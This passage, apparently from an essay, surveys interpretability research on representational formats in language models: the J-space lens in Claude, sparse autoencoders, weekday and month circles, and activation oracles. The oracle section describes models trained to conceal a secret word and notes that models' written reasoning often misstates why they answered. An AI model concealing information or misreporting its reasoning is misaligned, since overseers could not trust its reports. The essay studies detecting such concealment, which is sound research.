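The lookup path is somewhat like the memorised facts in people's verbal code, and the rough path is somewhat like their quantity code. In the triple-code model, however, people use memorised words for familiar sums and use quantities instead when memory fails, as it typically does for subtraction. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both paths on the same sum, and each provides information the other lacks. The moving finger is perhaps a closer human parallel, since exact and approximate representations both affect a single response, although they pull it in different directions.

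People and language models also share the compressed scale. Marjieh and colleagues predicted their models' ratings better with logarithmic differences between numbers than with plain differences. Combined with spelling, logarithmic differences explained 73% of the variation and plain differences explained 57%. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up this pattern from human judgements without having anything like neurons tuned to quantities.

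Much of the evidence for the triple-code model comes from patients who lost one code and kept another, and researchers could imitate such damage in a language model. They could remove the directions that carry numerical size from the model's vectors and check whether it could still answer 3 × 3 but no longer pick the larger of two numbers. They could then remove whatever supports the memorised facts and look for the opposite pattern. If each kind of damage spared the other ability, the comparison with people would rest on more than similar layouts.

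## How information passes between formats inside a network

The language models that misjudged whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger may have held the right comparison in a form that the rest of the network could not use for its answer. A transformer has no separate component for converting one form to another, so any conversion has to happen as a layer updates a token's vector or as attention carries information between tokens. To find a conversion, researchers have to locate the same information in two forms and work out which form each kind of output depends on.

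In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words, then studied what else the model uses them for. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their predictions from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work separately and share information through a small common workspace.

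### A direction for every word

The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the vector at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, both immediately and later in the text. If h₍ₗ,ₜ₎ is the vector of token *t* at layer *l*, and h₍final,ₜ′₎ is the vector of the same or a later token after the last layer, the researchers compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h₍final,ₜ′₎ / ∂h₍ₗ,ₜ₎

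over many positions in 1,000 texts. Each entry of the matrix Jₗ gives the average effect of one number at layer *l* on one number at the end. Multiplying Jₗ by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into word scores yields one direction at layer *l* for every token in the vocabulary. The average matters because in any single text a vector might affect the next word for reasons peculiar to that text.

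Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, that the direction for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8) and that the direction for "ant" is (0.8, −0.6). The vector (3, 1) scores 2.6 for "spider" and 1.8 for "ant", so the lens ranks "spider" higher. To swap the two concepts, a researcher exchanges the scores and rebuilds the vector:

1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.6 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.16, −0.12)

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but they found it in the model's middle layers with the lens. When they swapped it for "ant", leaving everything outside the directions for those two words unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

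A vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has numbers, so the word directions together may span the whole space of activation vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of vectors that are sums of a few word directions, usually 25 at most, in positive amounts. The closest such sum to an activation vector is its J-space part. This part accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the vectors at any layer. That figure depends on the limit on the number of words, so it measures how much of the activity a short list of words can capture, not how much of the network is set aside for words.

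The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth, it finds words for topics and intermediate results, which often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it mainly finds the next word of the output. The early layers may not yet contain anything that can be put into words, or the lens may work badly so far from the output.

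### Which outputs depend on the J-space

To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the vector, the researchers needed concept representations found without the lens. For the first experiment, they recorded the model's vector just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. About 6 to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's vector lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item from a given category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped the concept it had chosen for another. They did the same for the unstated step in two-step questions like the one about the spider, using vectors averaged over several texts that implied the same thing.

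| What the researchers swapped | The new item reached the model's top five answers | The answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |

The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original level, so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space. In the naming experiment, the figure fell from 5% to zero. The rest of the vector therefore seems to have less influence of its own on reasoning than the 28% might suggest. Part of what a model represents in other formats seems to affect its answer only after a layer has converted it into word directions.

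The model can also put something into the J-space on request. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and the lens detected "orange". When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the model's middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a topic brought it into the J-space less often than telling it to think about the topic, but more often than giving no instruction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude has trouble changing representations outside the J-space on request.

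The model can use one representation in the J-space for several purposes. The researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" while the model processed texts about the country's capital, language and continent. They used the same edit each time, and the model gave the right answer for China in each case. Over 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer 76 times (40%). Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words, and it usually failed where the original word had been weak in the J-space. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other form, or its representations of numbers may not line up with the directions for number words.

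### Converting a count into a word

The best evidence of conversion comes from a task in which the model continues a passage whose lines are all roughly the same length. To break a line in the right place, it has to track how many characters the line contains. It did this well, but the lens found no number words anywhere in the passage. Replacing every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line.

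When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words appeared at 20 positions in the same passage and the model answered "46". After the swap it answered "65", close to the 66 that the edit should have produced. They also asked for the first letter of the count, which requires the model to work out the number and then use it. It answered "F" before the swap and "S" after. The results were similar across 11 passages. The model evidently has the count in all three cases, but makes a word-like version of it only when a question requires one.

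When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was in the J-space whether the model had to continue the passage, spot a sentence in another language, name the language or name a famous author who wrote in it. Swapping it for "French" changed the answers to the last two tasks, and the author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so a representation can be in the J-space without contributing to the task.

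These experiments show that the model has two representations of the same information and uses them differently. As with the weekdays, that is not enough to show that they have different formats. A further test would be whether counts of 46 and 47 are close together in the representation that guides the line break but no closer than any other two words in the one the model uses to report the count. The contrast may not be that sharp, because the word-like representation seems to keep some of the order of the numbers. For a line of 40 characters, the lens found "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

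Converting information into the J-space can also lose some of it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, across all the layers where it carries this kind of content, and one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, it held nearly the whole list after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. In that case, the J-space represents the category well but does not distinguish the animals on the list from others. The list itself is not lost, because attention can still retrieve what the model stored at each earlier word.

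Another experiment mixed the starting vectors of two countries in varying proportions and put the mixture in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …". In the early layers, the vector changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the layer at which the J-space begins to carry content, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. Like Dretske's device that turns speeds into tones, the network discards differences of degree to produce a category. The switch appeared in the vector as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space.

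### What the model can do without it

To block the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, in order to disturb its reasoning and not just its choice of words. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

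The model's translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, working normally. So did its answers to trivia questions, although the multiple-choice test also draws on knowledge of facts. The model may need the J-space to produce a fact but not to recognise the right one among four options. Its performance on school-level mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written text could hold the intermediate results.

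Translation is a clear case of keeping content while changing its expression. When the researchers asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the word "Chinese". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model therefore seems to work out the opposite in a shared form close to English and to store separately which language the answer should be in.

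### Format, hub or the part nearest the output

Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache helped to develop the workspace theory that inspired the study. In their invited assessment, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark because it lets researchers test a version of the theory in detail. They see close parallels with the brain in the J-space's limited capacity, its role in deliberate reasoning and its wide influence, but they also note differences. The brain's workspace should have its own cells with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions among the same units that carry everything else. Signals in a brain also keep circulating through loops, while a transformer passes each vector through its layers once. Because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, they advise caution about comparing it with a human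 mind.

At any moment, a few words score very high in J-space and the rest score close to zero. Dehaene and Naccache would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they think people's conscious thought also relies on such symbols. But a checklist would show the same pattern without any rules for combining its items. A sentential format needs such rules, and the lens provides only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are connected.

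In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long suppose that a model might have a real workspace that the J-space only approximates. That workspace could contain a single representation of dogs where the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", and it could have different representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. If so, the role-filler structure that McCoy and colleagues found in other models might be part of the workspace even though the lens cannot show it.

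They also doubt that the representations form one unified system. Some could be available because they are useful in arithmetic and others because they are useful in stories, with little contact between the two. The lens would still group them together because it selects directions that promote future words. The evidence for a hub includes the finding that the next layer amplified word directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that specialise in passing word directions from token to token. After the top 1% of these heads were removed, the model could report a concept the researchers had inserted 9% of the time, down from 54%. But as Butlin and colleagues point out, a method that looks for directions with large effects on later output is bound to find some with large effects inside the network too.

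Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models, has an explanation for why the shared directions would be near those of the output words. Once a model has recognised the name Michael Jordan, many later processes might use the fact that he played basketball, so it helps if they all read it from the same direction. Any shared direction would work, but one of these processes is producing the word "basketball", and since that happens in many texts, training keeps pulling the shared direction towards the one for the word. A process that only ever passes information to one other process doesn't need this convention and can use any direction.

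Nanda and two colleagues also repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The results on multiple languages replicated, the results on reporting and controlling a concept were weaker, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is less capable or because of mistakes in the setup. For two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unstated step. This would fit a simpler mechanism, in which the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", so changing France changes the answer without any reasoning step. In Claude, swapping the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is good evidence against the simpler mechanism there. Nanda thinks the questions given to Qwen may have been too easy.

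The evidence supports describing the J-space as a hub more than as a separate format. Operations seem to read the J-space and the rest of the vector in the same general way, along directions, but more of them use the J-space. If the J-space were merely the part of the medium nearest to the output, that would explain why the lens can find it, but not why the model's answer to a question about legs depends on the concept "spider", which it never mentions. The hub's boundaries probably differ from those of the J-space, because what the lens can detect depends on the vocabulary. In Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, Nanda's group found single tokens meaning "what does this mean" that became active on ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary would have had no single token for that phrase.

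### Pictures and words

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is verbal because a language model can act only by producing words. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual component. A model that produces only words still needs a way to convert pictures into the shared form. Commonly, a separate network turns patches of the image into vectors, which then pass through the language model alongside the text vectors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a picture of a face, the lens showed that it had recognised a face, so at least some visual information becomes word-like.

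Wu and colleagues generalise this in their semantic hub hypothesis, named after a theory that the brain has a central store of meaning connected to separate areas for each sense. They found that the vectors of inputs with the same meaning become similar in a model's intermediate layers, whether the inputs are in different languages or are text, code, images or sounds. Converting these vectors directly into words tends to give words in the language that dominated the model's training. Changing the shared representation of one kind of input also predictably changed the model's output for other kinds, so the similarity is not just a by-product of training.

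Similarity of this kind is relative. A photograph of a cat can be closer to the word "cat" than to the word "car" while all the photographs remain far from all the words. The photographs would then be arranged like the words but in a different region, as Hu and colleagues found for digits and number words. A layer would still have to translate between the regions before a process that has learned to use words could use a picture.

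In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues measured what happens when this step comes late. They compared picture and text versions of tasks that models do better with text, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list, and identified the parts of the model that each version depended on. These parts were largely different for pictures and text, although they did similar things. The vectors for the picture came to resemble those for the equivalent text only in the later layers.

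Information moves in one direction through a transformer, so if a picture's vectors take on a usable form at layer 24 of 32, the question's tokens can retrieve that form only in the remaining eight layers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore took the picture's vectors from a later layer, inserted them at an earlier one and let the model continue. Averaged over several tasks and models, this closed about a third of the gap in accuracy between pictures and text. A model that scored 90% on the text version and 75% on the picture version would now score about 80% on the pictures. The result is a rough measure of how much late conversion lowers accuracy, since the vectors also go through some layers twice and may benefit from the extra processing. The rest of the gap could come from details that the model never extracted from the picture.

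Models that learn to produce both pictures and text from the start seem to pass visual information to text differently from models built by adding vision to an existing language model. Serra and colleagues found in *The Narrow Gate* that the first kind keeps the vectors for images and text further apart, and that visual information reaches the text mainly through a single token placed just after the image. Blocking that token made the model much worse at understanding images, and by editing it the researchers could change what the model said the image showed. In the models with added vision, the information came from many of the image's tokens. This is at least compatible with the prediction by Gurnee and colleagues, since a model that has to produce pictures has a reason to keep a separate visual format. However, finding image and text vectors in separate regions is weak evidence of separate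 formats, and Serra and colleagues were not looking for a visual workspace.

A gate of this kind is a direct translator with very limited capacity. Even if an image takes up 1,000 tokens, everything the text can learn through the gate has to fit into one vector. That vector might keep most of what is needed to answer a question about the image's general subject, but it could completely lose the answer to a question about a small sign in the background. Reading from many image tokens avoids this limit, but each token then has to be converted separately, often late in the network.

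The results on line breaks and pictures suggest that networks use both of the arrangements compared earlier, direct connections between formats and a shared hub. The character count guides the line break without going through the hub, as one would expect for a connection that the model uses constantly in training. The hub is useful for questions that training could not have prepared the model for, such as one about the first letter of the count. But going through the hub can lose detail, as when a list of animals became little more than a category in the J-space, and each conversion uses some of a fixed number of layers. A model that answers a question about a picture often has to use layers on conversion before it can start reasoning.

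## What several formats would mean for interpretability

A later layer of a network can use a fact only if it arrives in a suitable form, and a researcher reading the network has much the same problem. Each method of reading activation vectors looks for one kind of organisation, and it usually returns a result even when the network organises its information differently.

| Method | What the researcher gets | What the method assumes |
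|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one direction for a property chosen in advance | the property varies along a line |
| Sparse autoencoder | a large dictionary of directions, few of them active at once | the vector is a checklist |
| Manifold method | a curve or surface through measured points | the points in between also mean something |
| Role-filler analysis | vectors for items and for roles | items stay the same when their roles change |
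| Verbal readout | a text | the content fits into sentences |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy activation vectors through a wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active at once. Each unit has its own direction, so the copy is a weighted sum of a few directions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable. When the researchers amplified a unit that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

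### Seven days, seven features

Suppose a network places the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, each 51.4 degrees from the next, with Sunday at 0 degrees. Four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to rebuild all seven points exactly. Monday, at (0.62, 0.78), is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up". Every day except Sunday needs two directions. But the training of a sparse autoencoder penalises active units as well as copying errors, for example with

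loss = squared copying error + λ × number of active units

If λ is 0.1, the four-direction dictionary has a penalty of 0.2 for six of the days. A dictionary with one direction per day also copies perfectly, and its penalty is only 0.1 for each day, so training favours it. The researcher then finds a Monday feature, a Tuesday feature and so on, and no single feature indicates that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

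The dictionary as a whole still contains the order of the days. Tuesday's direction scores 0.62 along Monday's, while Thursday's scores −0.90, so someone who knew which seven features to compare could rebuild the circle. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the circle and the seven features are informationally equivalent, but someone who inspects the features one at a time will not see the circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder and kept only those that reproduced at least 85% of the variation in the vectors. None of these had a compact group of features for a whole curve. Individual features responded to single days or to a stretch of years, and their responses overlapped. The angles between features were a poor guide to which ones belonged together, and statistics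 on which features tended to be active together worked better.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains some known problems with autoencoders. Two training runs can yield different dictionaries because a curve can be cut up in many equally good ways. Steering a model with one feature can also push the model's vector off the curve. On the circle above, adding the whole Thursday direction to Monday's vector gives a vector of length 0.45 that points between Tuesday and Wednesday. In experiments with an artificial circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 units spread all their units around the circle, because each extra unit slightly reduced the loss. An autoencoder that uses many units on one circle may have too few left for rarer features.

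Manifold methods can make the opposite error, giving meaning to points between weekdays that have no meaning in the network. Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's vectors smoothly along a weekday curve, but close to the output. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved them at an early layer in *Spokes, not a Ring*, the output changed in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between.

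They also looked for what the points between days might represent, such as the time of day, since late on Tuesday is nearly Wednesday. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

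Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. The vector mostly stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven, and that colours, for example, might behave differently. For weekdays, at least, an autoencoder's seven features are a better description than the circle suggests, although they leave out the order of the days.

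### Who chases whom

If a network only added word features together, no method could tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The more worrying case is when the network keeps the roles but the tool loses them. With the small tensor product used earlier, "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Suppose the researcher's dictionary has one direction for cats in either role, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and one for dogs, (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). Both sentences then score 0.71 on each direction, and the dictionary reconstructs both as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

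An autoencoder with enough units could avoid this by learning a separate direction for each word in each role. Cats as subject would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and cats as object (0, 1, 0, 0). The dictionary would then distinguish the sentences, but the two directions are at right angles, so it would not show that both directions stand for cats. The relation between the items would be lost, as it was with the weekdays.

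Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. A dictionary of 34 million units could cover 500,000 pairings of words with roles. But 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs make 100 billion simple sentences of the form "cats chase dogs", so no dictionary could have a unit for each. Chalmers shows why this matters with a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

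### A circle the model does not calculate with

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so finding the right layout does not show that the network calculates with it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's vectors made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is evidence that the model used that information.

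A network may also use information in a different form from the one a probe finds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though probes find the months arranged in a circle at the word "August", where half a turn would give the same answer.

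The evidence comes from moving parts of the model's state between questions. When the researchers inserted the state in which the model had just added 6 and 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the state from a month question into an addition question, the model gave the sum as 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. States from two month questions that both had the answer "March", but whose sums were 3 and 15, led to different numbers. The addition happens at layer 18, in 28 neurons that the model also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Probes could not reliably find a circle of months where the model produces its answer until layers 22 to 25.

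The model's mistakes also fit this account. If it rotated a circle, passing December would be no harder than staying within the year, but most of its errors on offsets of up to a year came from questions whose answers went past the end of the cycle. When it got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the inserted state still yielded the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had the sum but failed to convert it into the right month (here, June).

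The calculation does use circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits ordinary addition. A researcher who trusted the probe for months would identify the right kind of format but misunderstand the calculation. The probes for these smaller circles, trained only on addition, could also steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. That is much better evidence that the model uses these circles than a probe's accuracy, although the steering had to be ten times as strong as the model's own signal.

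### Listing what a model believes

Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", which would explain AI systems through their attitudes to propositions. He sees the central challenge as thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes as they arise. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a system that represents a war might believe that one has begun or be trying to start one.

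If these states had a sentential format, logging them would be a realistic aim because the same parts would recur. If a model is reading about 100 people and 50 countries, a separate probe for each proposition like "Greg lives in Italy" would require 5,000 probes. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses one probe to identify names, one to identify countries and one to detect which name goes with which country. These three probes can detect any of the combinations, but only of kinds that the researchers specify in advance. The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on indefinitely. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time.

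He does not think the project requires a language of thought. A mouse's map-like representation of places can be right or wrong about the world, so he counts it as a generalised propositional attitude, and he suggests that its content could be specified as a spatial structure. This keeps the project possible in principle, but some log entries would not be sentences.

Putting such entries into words would lose or add information, as it did with the traveller's strip map. A network with such a map would support 20 sentences about the villages' order and distances, and there may be no fact about which of them it is currently judging to be true. If the log records that Cedar is 1 kilometre from Birch, but the network's position for Cedar is only accurate to within 2 kilometres, the log is more precise than the network's map. For the uncertain weekdays, "The flight leaves on Monday" also leaves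 out the doubt, and "70% Monday" requires a rule for turning a distance from the centre of a circle into a probability.

A log could also make a network's information look more unified than it is. After researchers edited the language model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers reports that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The log entry "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would fit the model's travel advice but mislead a reader about how it completes that prompt.

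### Tools that answer in words

Many current models write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, but Chalmers notes that this text often misstates why the model gave its answer and probably leaves out a lot. Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activation vectors, a task that Pan and colleagues named LatentQA in 2024. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions asking for the words just before or after the recorded vectors.

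An activation oracle is typically a copy of the model it examines, with extra training. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, an early layer adds a recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own vector *h*, after rescaling *v* to the length of *h*:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of *v*. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) therefore have the same effect on the oracle. If a model encoded information in the length of its vectors, that information would not reach the oracle.

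One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food, and the oracle received only vectors from a sentence that gave the person's name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the openly available models, up from about 5% without the special training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts may not have been robustly present in the vectors, which could partly explain the low scores. The models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about these people but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

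Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave four oracles the secret-word task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. The oracles were right in 17% to 65% of cases. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal, and one oracle reported higher average confidence when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked better. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated questioning gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

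All four oracles did better when they had to choose from 20 candidate words, in some cases more than twice as well. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that when the oracles answer in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer. But a list of candidates helps only an investigator who already knows roughly what a model might be hiding.

The errors in less controlled tests are what we would expect from a poor translation into sentences. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up answers when pressed for detail. If a vector contains only a rough indication of a goal or plan, an oracle that has to name a specific one must add detail, like the friend who had to put villages somewhere on her map. But these errors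 do not show that the vectors were in another format, since a badly trained oracle could make the same errors with a sentence-like source.

An oracle can also answer correctly by recovering the text near a vector and paraphrasing it, without reading anything deeper, because much of its training consists of predicting the surrounding words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test for this, which records vectors for the same words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. The paper's new training data reduced vagueness and invented answers by a modest but significant amount. Oracles can also miss particular concepts, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information that is present in a vector from information that an oracle can put into words.

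In most of these tests the right answer is a word or a short description, which should suit a verbal tool. A better test of whether format matters would use the five-by-five grid of arbitrary words that language models can learn from a prompt. Researchers could ask an oracle how far apart two of the words are and compare its errors with those of a method that reads the distance from the grid-like surface. If the oracle did as well on distances as on single words, there would be much less reason to worry about verbal readouts.

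### Does the notion of format add anything?

One objection to describing a network's formats is that they add nothing once every step of its calculation is known. Feucht and colleagues can specify which neurons add 6 to 8 and which directions these neurons write to, and calling the result "analog" would not improve their predictions. Chalmers considers a similar objection to explaining AI systems by their goals and beliefs, since one could in principle predict everything a system does from facts about its algorithm. He replies that people may be unable to follow an explanation in terms of the algorithm, and that it would miss generalisations and fail to give the system's reasons. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that writing a whole language model as a single mathematical function would not by itself explain what the model does in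 any particular context.

Classifying representations by format is useful only if it helps researchers predict things they would otherwise have to discover case by case. They can use it to predict which tool is likely to fail. If a variable lies on a curve, autoencoders should divide it up differently from one training run to the next. If a vector combines items with roles, a list of word features should fail to distinguish sentences that contain the same words, but a probe for binding should succeed. If a quantity varies smoothly, a verbal readout should round it. Researchers can make these predictions before they know which neurons are involved, and the predictions can be wrong. For example, describing the weekdays as a continuous circle implied that the points between days had a meaning, and the evidence so far is against it.

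Most of the support for this defence comes from explaining failures after they happened, as with the unstable dictionaries. Researchers could test it more fairly by taking a dozen variables, such as ages, months, temperatures and grammatical roles, classifying the format of each from a few interventions, and predicting which information each tool would lose before running the tools. If these predictions were no better than ones made without the notion of formats, the objection would hold for interpretability, however useful the notion is in the study of minds.
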